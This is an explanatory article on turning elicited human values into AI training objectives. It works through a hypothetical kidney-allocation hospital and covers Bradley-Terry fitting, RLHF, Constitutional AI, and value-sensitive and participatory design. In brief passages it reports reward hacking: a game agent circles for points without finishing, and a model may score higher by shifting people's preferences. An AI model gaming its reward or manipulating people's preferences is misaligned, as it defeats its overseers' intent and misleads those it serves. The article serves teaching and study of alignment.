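# Eliciting human values to specify training objectives for learned models

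## From what people value to what a model is trained to do

In AI development, value elicitation means asking people what matters to them and using their answers to decide what a model should learn to do. Developers ask users, the general public or groups the system will affect, through surveys, ranking tasks, interviews or organised deliberation. They then convert the answers into a training objective, the standard that training pushes a model to meet. This objective may be a numerical score or a written set of principles.

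Developers turn to elicitation because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a fair decision. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is which values to encode and who has the right to decide. Elicitation is relevant to both, because people's answers serve as training data and asking them gives them a say. Gabriel cautions that such data cannot settle the normative part alone, because people can be mistaken about what is right and a record of their choices shows only what they chose.

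### A hospital and its kidney patients

Suppose a hospital has more patients waiting for kidneys than kidneys available, and wants software that ranks the patients as its community would. In practice, a national body in the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, keeps the registry and designs allocation policy, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues explain in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). But computational tools already help match donors with patients there, and several research groups have proposed guiding such tools by the moral preferences of the people concerned.

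The hospital first has to choose whom to ask. A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. Transplant coordinators are direct stakeholders because they work with the software. Patients, families and donors are indirect stakeholders, who may never see it. Researchers have asked nephrologists, patients and the general public about kidney allocation. Keswani and colleagues interviewed members of the public to learn how lay people think kidneys should be allocated. Any group the hospital leaves out has no influence on the later steps.

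Then it has to ask. A common format is the pairwise comparison. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed each participant two hypothetical patients and asked which should have priority for a single available kidney. Eight features described each patient:

- number of child dependents
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the immune system rejects the organ
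- obesity level
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- number of past violent crimes
- hours of work per week the patient could expect to manage afterwards

Each session had 60 such pairs. The researchers took the eight features from transplant practice and earlier studies, so participants had no way to show that they cared about anything else, such as whether a patient had once donated a kidney.

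The hospital keeps a table of the results. Each row holds the features of two patients and the respondent's choice between them. The table doesn't include the respondent's reasons or, unless someone recorded it, how hard the choice was. The hospital derives an objective from the table, usually by fitting a scoring rule that combines many people's choices. It then trains the software on that objective and uses the software with real patients. Because medicine and opinion change, the hospital later asks the community again. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 articles on value alignment and defined it as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Under that definition, returning to the community is part of alignment.

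### Values, judgements and rewards

A value is something a person regards as important in general, such as fairness or saving lives. A preference ranks particular options. For example, someone may prefer a policy that favours patients who have waited a long time to one that favours parents. A judgement is a verdict on a case, such as that patient A should get this kidney. A stated preference is what a person says or indicates they prefer when asked.

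The hospital cares about its community's values but has to infer them from the judgements its comparison task collects. The inference can go wrong even when everyone answers sincerely. For example, two respondents may both pick a patient with two children, one because of the children and the other because that patient has waited longer. Gabriel also distinguishes between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as things an AI system might follow. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got what he had instructed but not what he wanted. People can also want things that are bad for them, or want them only because they lack some information.

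In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome or response, and a faulty rule produces faulty behaviour. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent went in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

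A programmer can write a reward function for a game. For kidney allocation or conversation, developers try to learn one from people's judgements, and the learned approximation is called a reward model. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and that researchers do not always say which they mean.

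### The Bradley-Terry formula

To recover a reward function from choices, developers have to assume something about how the one produces the other. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use the term preference model for this assumption: a statistical link between a reward function that nobody can observe and the choices that a person makes. (A reward model, by contrast, is the thing developers fit once they have made the assumption.)

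The commonest preference model is Bradley-Terry. It gives every option a score, and it sets the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to the difference of their scores:

ln [ P(A) / P(B) ] = s(A) − s(B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person picks A, P(B) is the probability that they pick B, the two add up to one, and s(A) and s(B) are the scores. Solving for the probability gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

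In the kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues scored each patient with a weighted sum of features. This example uses only two of the features, with invented weights of 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life gained. Patient A has 2 dependents and would gain 5 years, for a score of 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 12 years, for a score of 1.2. The difference of 0.3 gives odds of e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1, so under the formula A has a 57% chance of being chosen. That chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 88% if A's score were higher by 2.

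The moral content of the rule lies in the ratio of the weights. With weights of 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life, one dependent counts for as much as five years of life. The absolute level of the scores carries no information, because adding 10 to both patients' scores leaves every probability unchanged. The meaning of the 57% depends on whose answers were used to fit the weights. If they came from one person, it describes how often that person would choose A if shown the same pair repeatedly. With pooled answers, it describes roughly what share of the community would choose A, and the same figure could come from a community split 57 to 43 between people who are each quite certain or from one whose members all waver.

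In practice the hospital has the choices and needs the weights, so it picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Each row of the table adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the option the respondent chose. For the pair above, the penalty is about 0.55 if the respondent chose A and 0.85 if they chose B. The best weights give the smallest total penalty. If many respondents chose patients like B, the fit would shift weight from dependents towards years of life.

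### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A scoring rule over eight features can rank patients on its own. Text is harder to score because no short list of features captures what makes an answer good. Suppose the hospital also wants a language model assistant that reads the case files and drafts a recommendation with reasons. Developers usually train such a system on people's judgements using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

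Lambert describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and a person, usually a paid annotator, marks the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train the reward model, which is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for each response. The Bradley-Terry formula and the negative logarithm penalty stay the same, but the score now comes from the network instead of a weighted sum. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

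Comparisons suit the purpose because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But they only rank answers relative to each other. If both drafts about a kidney patient contain errors, the annotator still marks one as better, and the reward model learns to score it higher. In the final step, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores responses they never saw, so any mistakes in its scoring affect what the language model learns to produce.

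RLHF was the technique behind the first ChatGPT. It is now one component of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert groups it with instruction tuning, which teaches format and the basics of following requests, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF is used for qualities that can't be checked automatically, largely style and preferences that people find hard to quantify.

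### Training from written principles

The other main route starts from a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train a model or to judge its responses. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, and Lambert describes its two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt and repeatedly revises its answer in light of a principle from the list, and developers then train the model on the final versions. In the second, a language model reads two responses along with principles from the constitution and selects the response that fits them better. Its choices replace human comparisons, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF.

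The hospital could write: "Favour the patient who has waited longest, unless another would gain many more years of life." A model would then apply that sentence to thousands of pairs of draft recommendations. The community would influence those judgments only through the wording of the sentence, and the model's interpretation of "many more years" would determine a large number of cases that nobody in the community had considered.

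Constitutions have changed since 2022. Anthropic describes its earlier one as a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, a longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, because it believes a model that understands those reasons will handle new situations better. Claude models use the document to generate training material, including conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses. It is also Anthropic's final authority on how the models should behave. Developers write most constitutions themselves, though Anthropic has also experimented with principles from members of the public.

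### Reliability and validity

Both routes depend on the quality of people's answers. Measurement theory has two standards for this, reliability and validity. An answer is reliable to the extent that the same person would give it again if asked the same question, and valid to the extent that it measures what the asker thinks it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) quotes a shorter version from political science: reliability is "can it be repeated?" and validity is "is it right?" According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

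A measurement can be repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose a respondent always favours the patient who will be able to work longer hours. The hospital might conclude that she values economic contribution, when she actually takes working hours as a sign of good health. If it asked her every week, it would get the same answer and misread it in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an error of this kind in American health care, where models for choosing patients for extra support used the cost of past care as a measure of need. Patients with poor access to care had cost less, so the models understated these patients' needs.

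Inconsistent answers to the same question are hard to interpret. Researchers who test reliability assume that what they are measuring has stayed the same, but people do change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. Some participants in the kidney survey gave different answers to the same pair on different occasions. Keswani and colleagues had to ask whether the cause was reflection or a lapse of attention, and whether a system should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither.

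Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list the working assumptions of standard RLHF: each person has a preference about the response in front of them, the annotation task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They argue that researchers have put great effort into combining answers and too little into checking whether those answers are preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly treat the collection of comparisons as a kind of survey, in which the wording and the screen affect the result. Reliable elicitation for a training objective therefore depends as much on evidence about people as on the quality of the algorithms.

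McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous agents may shape the development of human values as well as act on them, a difficulty that ordinary opinion surveys seldom face on the same scale. By the time of the hospital's second survey, its coordinators have spent a year reading lists that put parents near the top, and some may have come to think that parents belong there. If the new answers give more weight to dependents, the hospital cannot easily tell whether the software had captured the community's values correctly or had changed them. Under some training objectives, a model can even score higher by changing people's preferences. So besides whether elicitation can inform objectives at all, there is the question of how a model's influence on people affects the validity of their answers.

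## Value-sensitive and participatory design, and the step from values to an objective

In the kidney survey, the researchers chose eight features before any participant answered a question. Two design traditions older than RLHF focus on this earlier stage, when someone decides whose concerns matter and what a system should take into account. Value-sensitive design asks designers to investigate the values a technology affects, from the start of a project onward. Participatory design brings the people concerned into the design work itself. Both can draw out reasons and objections that a table of choices leaves out. Somebody still has to turn those reasons into an instruction, a formula or a training objective, and the people who gave them often have little part in that step.

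### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s, when computer designers spoke almost entirely of "users". Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, put the emphasis on ethical values and divide the work into three kinds of investigation:

- In a conceptual investigation, designers work out who the technology will affect, which values are at stake and what they mean by each one.
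- In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how people understand those values, which ones they put first, and whether their actions match their words.
- In a technical investigation, they study which values the features of a technology support or obstruct, and how a new design could do better.

The conceptual work affects the validity of every later step. Friedman and colleagues analysed trust online as a relationship between people, in which I trust you if you could harm me and I believe you won't. Other researchers used "trust" for systems that perform as expected. If the hospital asked patients whether they trusted its ranking software, some would answer about its accuracy and others about the goodwill of the people behind it.

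Technical investigations often find a ranking of values already built into a system. Friedman and Hendry describe a notification service for office groups in which one person's wish for privacy overrode the others' wish to know what that person was doing. A newspaper's computer system did the reverse and let editors open reporters' drafts without asking. Some reporters responded by saving drafts under obscure file names.

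Designers can begin with any of the three investigations and are meant to move back and forth among them. Published AI studies rarely report doing so. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies that applied the method to AI systems. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, but only one reported repeating a phase. Others may have done so without reporting it.

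Friedman and Hendry define stakeholders by role. A transplant coordinator is a direct stakeholder at work and becomes an indirect one if her own kidneys fail. One common indirect role is the "human data point", a person whose details are in a system they cannot open. Every patient on the hospital's list has this role. Designers using the method also think about people who would misuse the system, such as a doctor who exaggerates a patient's condition to move that patient up the list. They also look for groups outside the mainstream, including people who have been in prison. People who have been in prison have an interest in whether the ranking counts past violent crimes, but a sample of the general public might include very few of them. Friedman and Hendry concede that no procedure guarantees a complete list of stakeholders.

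### Working fairness down to a number

An engineer cannot build a value such as fairness directly. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes two operations that connect a value to a design. Conceptualising a value means saying what it is, largely without regard to the setting. Specifying it means translating it into requirements for a particular design. In a health app, for example, the requirements depend on how the designers conceptualise privacy. If they understand it as secrecy, they will collect as little data as possible. If they understand it as control, they will build screens on which people choose what to share. If they understand it as information flowing only where people find it fitting, for instance to a doctor but not to an employer, they will need rules about data flows inside the app.

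Van de Poel organises the specification into a values hierarchy with three levels: values at the top, norms that define what respecting a value means in a given context, and design requirements at the bottom.

Suppose the hospital holds workshops with patients, families and coordinators, and everyone agrees that the ranking should be fair. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) lists several incompatible conceptions of fairness. A view that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls favours whatever distribution leaves the worst-off people best off. An Aristotelian view requires treating like cases alike. Michael Walzer held that each kind of good, such as health or work, has its own principles of just distribution. If the hospital's design team picks the Rawlsian view, it needs five lines to get from the value to something it can measure: the value, the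 chosen conception, a norm, a requirement and a measurement.

| Level | What the hospital writes down | What the stakeholders did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The ranking should be fair. | Nothing; they asked for this. |
| Conception | Fairness means doing the most for the worst off. | This conception over its rivals |
| Norm | Patients who would fare worst without a transplant come first. | "Worst off" as a poor outlook, instead of a long wait or a short life so far |
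| Design requirement | A patient's score rises with the risk of dying within a year on the waiting list. | Death as the harm that counts, and one year as the period |
| Measurable term | A statistical model estimates that risk from past patients' records. | The records, the predictors and the model |

These choices can reverse the result. Suppose patient A has waited six years and has an 8% risk of dying in the next year, while patient B has waited two years and has a 20% risk. The hospital's norm puts B first. A hospital that took "worst off" to mean "has waited longest" would put A first. So would a hospital that regarded all medically eligible patients as like cases and served them in order of arrival. All three hospitals could truthfully report that they had followed the community's wish for fairness.

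The last line of the table involves a different kind of error. If some patients' records are thin because they had poor access to care, the model may underestimate their risk, much as the cost of past care understated need in the American example that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. The hospital also cannot copy its norm from another field. Arzberger and colleagues note that helping the worst off in lending means approving fewer loans that people cannot repay, whereas in health care it means missing fewer diagnoses.

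Even if the hospital could measure risk perfectly, it would still have to decide how much risk should count. In the invented scoring rule used earlier, one dependent added 0.5 to a patient's score and one year of life gained added 0.1. If the hospital adds risk to the rule with a weight of 1, B's extra 12 percentage points of risk add 0.12, about as much as one more year of life. With a weight of 5, they add 0.6, more than a dependent does. The hierarchy gives no reason to prefer either weight. Researchers usually get such weights by fitting them to people's choices, as they have done for allocating kidneys and donated food.

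Designers can also read a hierarchy from the bottom up by asking why they want each requirement. In the kidney survey, this is easy to answer for years on the waiting list (fairness) and child dependents (the welfare of families). The most likely answer for past violent crimes is more awkward, because it is that people with a violent past deserve less. A community that would reject this principle in writing might still act on it when comparing two patients.

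Projects seldom document the steps from values to requirements this carefully. Cociancig and Heuer found that most technical investigations in their sample involved translating values into requirements, but few followed a set method. They also cite an earlier review of 17 projects outside AI, in which Winkler and Spiekermann found that researchers relied mostly on their own expertise for technical investigations and rarely on stakeholders' input. A written hierarchy at least gives stakeholders something to dispute, and the hospital could review its table line by line with the workshop participants.

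Checking the finished system is harder. According to van de Poel, there are currently no good methods for validating that a design embeds the values its makers intended. The hospital can test whether high-risk patients rise in the ranking. That would show whether the software meets the requirement, but not whether the community would consider the outcome fair.

### Participatory design

In participatory design, the people a technology affects help translate values into its design. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup et al., 2026) traces the tradition to Scandinavian workplaces, where researchers designed new technology with the workers it affected most. Newspaper typesetters are the classic case. The researchers involved them for an ethical reason, because their livelihoods were at stake, and an epistemic one, because they understood the work and were responsible for its quality.

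In participatory design, users, designers, managers and researchers negotiate the design throughout the project. Van de Poel likewise describes it as involving stakeholders in the design itself, not just in defining the problem. Much of the work happens in workshops meant to suspend the usual hierarchy, with researchers as facilitators. In one format, the Future Workshop, participants criticise the present situation, imagine a better one and then propose ways to get there. Participants also try, criticise and alter prototypes of the system.

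Prototypes help because people often cannot state their own standards. An experienced editor may see at once that a text is wrong but be unable to state the rule it breaks. Enni and colleagues argue that asking such people to describe their standards in the abstract tends to produce official policy or personal rationalisation. You learn more by giving them a text to correct.

A workshop participant can object to the question itself, propose something nobody had listed, and revise the result. In RLHF, by contrast, annotators don't select the prompts, set the question or decide how to combine the answers, and they cannot correct what the reward model learns from their answers. Enni and colleagues cite a warning from Birhane and colleagues that participation in AI can shrink to this kind of data sourcing, in which people generate data but have no share in the decisions.

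The drawback of workshops is their small scale. A preference dataset can hold many thousands of comparisons, while the workshops described below had between four and twelve participants in all. It is unclear how reliable results from such small groups are, because a different handful of people might have written different rules.

### Cases with language models

Few value-sensitive or participatory design projects have influenced how an AI system behaves. Cociancig and Heuer mention Zhu and colleagues, who worked on Wikipedia, among the researchers who adapted value-sensitive design to the algorithm itself. Three more recent projects concern language models, and they differ in how far they got towards shaping a model's behaviour.

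Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building a chatbot to answer questions from its articles. In late 2025 they held a Future Workshop with four senior editors. The editors worried about outdated articles and about the prototype's academic tone, which suited neither young readers nor the general public. They knew roughly what tone they wanted, but could not put it in a form developers could implement.

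A second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore started from texts. Each of the four editors, three of whom had attended the first workshop, received 20 real exchanges between users and the prototype and edited three of them beforehand. In one exchange, a user asked about train departures, and the chatbot gave the history and geography of the stations before saying that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, contained nothing false but left out context needed to avoid confirming a reader's prejudice. The group used such corrections to build a list of values, practices and limits, then discussed the contradictions in it.

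The researchers next presented four answers they had generated to provoke disagreement. One used a storyteller's voice, one addressed pupils as a friend would, one imitated social media, with emojis, and one was in the style of a plain-language assistant. Every correction now had to be supported by an entry in the list, and if none supported it, the group changed the list. The editors objected strongly to answers that addressed the reader directly or assumed what the reader knew. These objections had not come up in the first workshop or the first half of the second, although the group had discussed style both times.

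The editors ended with five values, such as "do not talk down to the reader", and twelve rules, which include opening with a summary paragraph, defining essential concepts, and avoiding figurative language. The developers then replaced the chatbot's conversational replies with impersonal entries that give a summary first, then an optional note on how the system interpreted the question, then details. They did this mainly by changing the instructions and material in the model's input and by restricting the form of its output. The editors therefore changed what the system writes without changing any training objective. Enni and colleagues report no measurements of how consistently the chatbot follows the rules or how readers respond to the new format.

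Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied people who use language models as research assistants. They recruited 12 participants through their own academic networks. The participants kept a diary for two weeks of moments when a model's response did not fit the situation, then each attended one of four workshops of about three hours. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked how to protect distressed interviewees, and the model replied that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would be untrue to her research approach.

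The groups used these incidents to identify the values at risk and then proposed controls they would like to have. These included a map showing which regions an answer draws on, sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use. Several groups regarded not using the model at all as a legitimate response. The study explored what users want, so no model changed as a result. Although the participants were highly educated and working on their own problems, they often struggled to connect an incident to a value and a value to a feature, and several of their proposals stayed abstract. They rarely mentioned values explicitly in the diaries and mostly described something going wrong.

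*AI for Abolition?* (Wang, Epps and colleagues, 2025) turns a community's principles into criteria for judging models. The researchers interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who try to repair harm without relying on punishment. Six of them joined a group session where they checked the researchers' reading of the interviews and imagined tools for a conflict they might mediate. The researchers then wrote twelve questions for judging a model's output, including whether it avoids words such as "punishment" and "should" and whether it acknowledges unequal power between the people involved. The paper describes a planned evaluation in which annotators would choose between pairs of responses and rate each response on every question. This would produce the comparisons that RLHF uses and a record of the reasons for them, but the paper reports no results from it.

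### Objections to both methods

Critics have long complained that researchers bring their own values to the data and then find them there. Friedman and Hendry print a list of 13 values that technology often affects, including privacy, autonomy, trust, courtesy and calmness. They report that Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche, among others, found the approach too universal. They accept that any list favours some groups over others, and that the original version of theirs relies on Western moral theories about duties and consequences. They defend having a list on practical grounds, because without one every project would have to start from nothing, and it would be harder to justify spending time and money on values that designers habitually neglect.

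The co-construction workshops offer some evidence on this dispute. Arzberger and colleagues deliberately gave participants no list of values, and the participants named replicability and intellectual humility, neither of which is on Friedman and Hendry's list. But the researchers still defined "value" and gave examples of what counted and what didn't, so leaving out the list reduced their influence on the answers but didn't remove it.

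*Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) takes up a more fundamental complaint, made by Manders-Huits, that the method cannot tell stakeholders' genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Gabriel's caution about records of choices applies here. Even if most people in the kidney survey gave obese patients lower priority, the hospital would not have learned that obese patients should get lower priority. Jacobs and Huldtgren conclude that designers need an ethical theory to justify putting one value ahead of another.

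They recommend moderately general theories, such as the sets of principles common in medical ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about the foundations of morality, but both can accept a principle of respect for autonomy in medical research. Each principle holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one.

Friedman and Hendry prefer to leave the choice of ethical theory to each project, citing van Wynsberghe's use of care ethics and Cummings's use of just war theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes how van Wynsberghe's framework for healthcare robots groups all care values under attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Van de Poel notes that some critics think the approach has too little moral theory, while others think it is too universalist. He takes this as a sign that designers work amid real moral disagreement, and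 thinks tying the method to a single theory is undesirable. He still wants collective deliberation about whether there are good reasons to pursue stakeholders' values.

Jacobs and Huldtgren's proposal solves part of the problem of writing a training objective. A principle of equal respect might give the hospital grounds to drop obesity from its formula, or to count it only where it affects the medical outcome. But it would not determine the number that weighs risk of death against years of life. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people balance the same principles very differently in the same case. Friedman and Hendry also admit that they have no principled framework for weighing one stakeholder's interests against another's.

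Critics also charge that participation is often token, and Enni and colleagues apply this criticism to their own project. The encyclopedia's management owns the chatbot and can override the editors' rules without asking them. Management also cares at least as much about reaching younger and less educated readers, while the editors were prepared to lose some readers to keep the tone. The researchers judge that the editors influenced the design but had no power over it. They propose making the editors formal co-owners, regularly reviewing the chatbot's answers with them, and requiring a formal editorial process before anyone overrides a rule. Wang and colleagues took the smaller precaution of returning their interpretation to the practitioners before building criteria on it.

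More participation also has drawbacks. Some of the researchers who kept diaries did not want to learn how to steer a model, and Arzberger and colleagues warn that asking users to take part in alignment can shift work onto people who lack the time for it. They think participation should be optional and that developers should remain responsible for harms and defaults.

The encyclopedia had a small professional staff with a shared standard, and it had decided before the workshops that the chatbot would answer only from its articles. A general assistant has neither, which is another reason the approach fits general-purpose models poorly. Friedman and Hendry say that value-sensitive projects have mostly dealt with fairly local settings, and that, viewed broadly enough, new technology affects all of humanity. Even the encyclopedia started with a model that a company had already trained according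 to its own priorities, so the editors could make only superficial changes.

One answer is to accept this division of labour. Participatory work on AI, as Enni and colleagues describe it, deals with systems adapted from general models for a particular community. The hospital could likewise hold workshops about its own assistant. It could not influence the training of the underlying model unless the developer sought wider input, as Anthropic did when it asked members of the public for principles.

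### Vetoes, weights and new cases

These methods work best for finding considerations that the designers missed. The editors noticed an accurate answer that could still mislead, which a comparison between two drafts would have recorded, at most, as a preference for the other draft. In the kidney case, a workshop could have added whether someone had previously donated a kidney to the list of features.

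They can also produce vetoes, as in a technique Van de Poel describes called value dams and flows. A flow is a feature that most stakeholders want, and designers should normally include it. A dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it even if others like it. Suppose former prisoners strongly object to counting past crimes. If the hospital treats the objection as a dam, it removes that term from the formula. A formula fitted to everyone's pooled choices would still penalise patients with a criminal record if enough respondents did, however strongly a minority objected. Someone must still decide how much opposition makes a dam. Van de Poel also warns that negotiations among stakeholders may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect those of marginalised groups and future generations.

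Values that everyone accepts can still conflict. One group in the co-construction workshops recognised a conflict between reliability and sustainability, and a participant asked how to make a good trade-off between them. Another participant proposed sliders, which would have left the answer to each user. Van de Poel lists cost-benefit analysis as one way to settle such conflicts, but it requires measuring the values on a common scale and therefore weighting them. Setting a minimum for each value avoids the common scale. The hospital might require that nobody above a certain risk of death waits behind a healthier patient, but it would still have to choose that level of risk.

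Written rules have a similar gap. Two of the encyclopedia's values, respecting the reader's time and providing appropriate context, conflict when a question is complicated. Under the workshop procedure, participants were supposed to add a priority wherever they could not resolve a contradiction, but the twelve rules have no order of precedence. At the end the group did rank its points by value and by effort of implementation. That ranking helps developers decide what to build first, but it doesn't establish which rule should give way in a particular answer, so that is left to the model each time. Four artificial examples exposed limits that a workshop and a half of discussion had not, so more examples would probably have exposed others.

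Agreement on a requirement can hide what a system needs to handle an unfamiliar case. Friedman and Hendry advise designers to look for features that people can support for different reasons, such as a home energy system that appeals to one person because it saves money and to another because it saves energy. Similarly, a coordinator may support counting years on the waiting list because the registry makes them easy to verify, and a patient may support it because long illness deserves relief. The hospital can build that requirement into its system. But suppose another patient spent four years on dialysis before anyone put her on the list. The coordinator's reason supports counting from registration, while the first patient's reason supports counting from the start of dialysis. A formula that contains only "years on the waiting list" gives her no credit for those four years.

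## Learning a reward function from stakeholders' choices

Workshops seldom settle how much waiting time should count against risk of death, so researchers usually infer such weights from people's choices. They pick the features that describe each option, generate pairs of options, ask people to choose one option from each pair, and fit the weights that best explain the choices. Then they test the fitted rule on choices they held back from the fitting. Respondents only choose between the options, while the researchers decide everything else, and some of the researchers' decisions can change the result as much as the respondents' choices do.

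### Choosing the features

Designers can reduce their own influence by letting the public propose the features. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In experiments from 2016 and 2017, they asked 100 people recruited online to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. The researchers kept these three attributes. The next most common were dependents, with 18 mentions, and criminal record, with 9.

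Because of that cut-off, a rule fitted to Freedman and colleagues' data cannot favour parents, whatever the respondents think about them. The kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues included both dependents and violent crimes, so a rule fitted to its data can take parenthood into account. Counting mentions also measures what comes to mind as much as what people endorse. Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 participants might have accepted criminal record if asked about it directly, and that the study's own instructions gave age as an example.

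*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives people who are not experts in reinforcement learning a procedure for deriving a reward function's features from stated objectives. The designer lists everything the system should achieve and asks why each item matters, repeating the question until the answers reach fundamental objectives. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to minimising time, and "drive smoothly" leads to minimising passengers' discomfort. Each fundamental objective then needs at least one measurable outcome, such as trip duration in seconds. Because the list of outcomes is usually too long, the designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others. An algorithm then finds the minimum-cost set that covers the list, where an outcome is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.

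Choosing how to measure an objective remains a matter of judgement. Shi and Knox's driving example uses peak acceleration as a proxy for collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has high peak acceleration and no collision. Shi and Knox recommend using several measurements for one objective so that a system cannot easily exploit the flaws of any one.

Language models can also propose the features. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have one model play a stakeholder and another a facilitator. The two discuss a task, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and produce a short list of features as code, for example the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. This saves labour, but because the stakeholder is simulated, the list may omit considerations that only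 the people affected would raise.

### Choosing the options

Respondents can choose only among the options they see. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines this limit in San Francisco's public school assignment system. Starting in 2011, families ranked schools, and an algorithm assigned children to satisfy those rankings as far as places allowed. By 2018 the school board had voted to redesign the system, which had failed to produce diverse classrooms or equal access to good schools.

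Families in San Francisco could rank any of 72 elementary schools, but no ranking could express what the district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted, which was good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods so that children did not have to leave them. A family without a car might put a nearby school first because no bus went to a better one, and the algorithm would treat that as a preference for the nearby school. According to Robertson and Salehi, systems of this kind rely on the assumptions that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences cover everything relevant that people value, and that some combination of them is best for the group. The last assumption failed in San Francisco because the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

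People asked to choose between two kidney patients likewise cannot say that the hospital should recruit more donors. This matters little for software that only ranks patients, since it cannot recruit anyone and somebody has to receive the kidney. It matters more if the hospital presents the survey as the community's opinion on kidney care. Robertson and Salehi do not reject preferences as a source of information. They suggest, among other things, that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools, and that the public could deliberate about which factors to include.

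It also matters whether designers ask about individual decisions or overall results. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object that asking which patient should get an organ confuses means with ends. Someone may favour the sicker patient because they believe this saves the most lives overall, which is a prediction about the system and could be wrong. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the yearly results of two whole allocation systems. In one pair, option B gave 10.4 years of extra life per donor heart, against 9.7 for option A, and 67.4% of patients who received no transplant survived a year on the waiting list, against 53.5%. But only 57.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities received a heart under B, against 62.6% under A.

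The systems in such pairs need not exist or even be possible. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill's method draws a random value for each feature from a plausible range and treats the combination as an "imagined trajectory", a summary of a course of events that nobody has observed or simulated. Researchers can therefore learn what people think of a bad lockdown without anyone imposing one. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, and the method shows the pair about which the answers so far leave the most doubt.

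They tested the method on lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. Its reward functions agreed better with the true ones than those a language model wrote directly from a task description. The labels came from a known reward function or from a language model, so the tests do not show how people would judge imagined trajectories. People may struggle to judge situations that could never occur, such as hospitals overflowing while almost nobody is ill.

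### Collecting the choices and fitting the weights

For the second stage of the kidney-exchange study, Freedman and colleagues reduced each feature to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, and half of the respondents saw the two patients in reverse order on the screen, to cancel out any effect of position. Respondents chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer in 6.4%.

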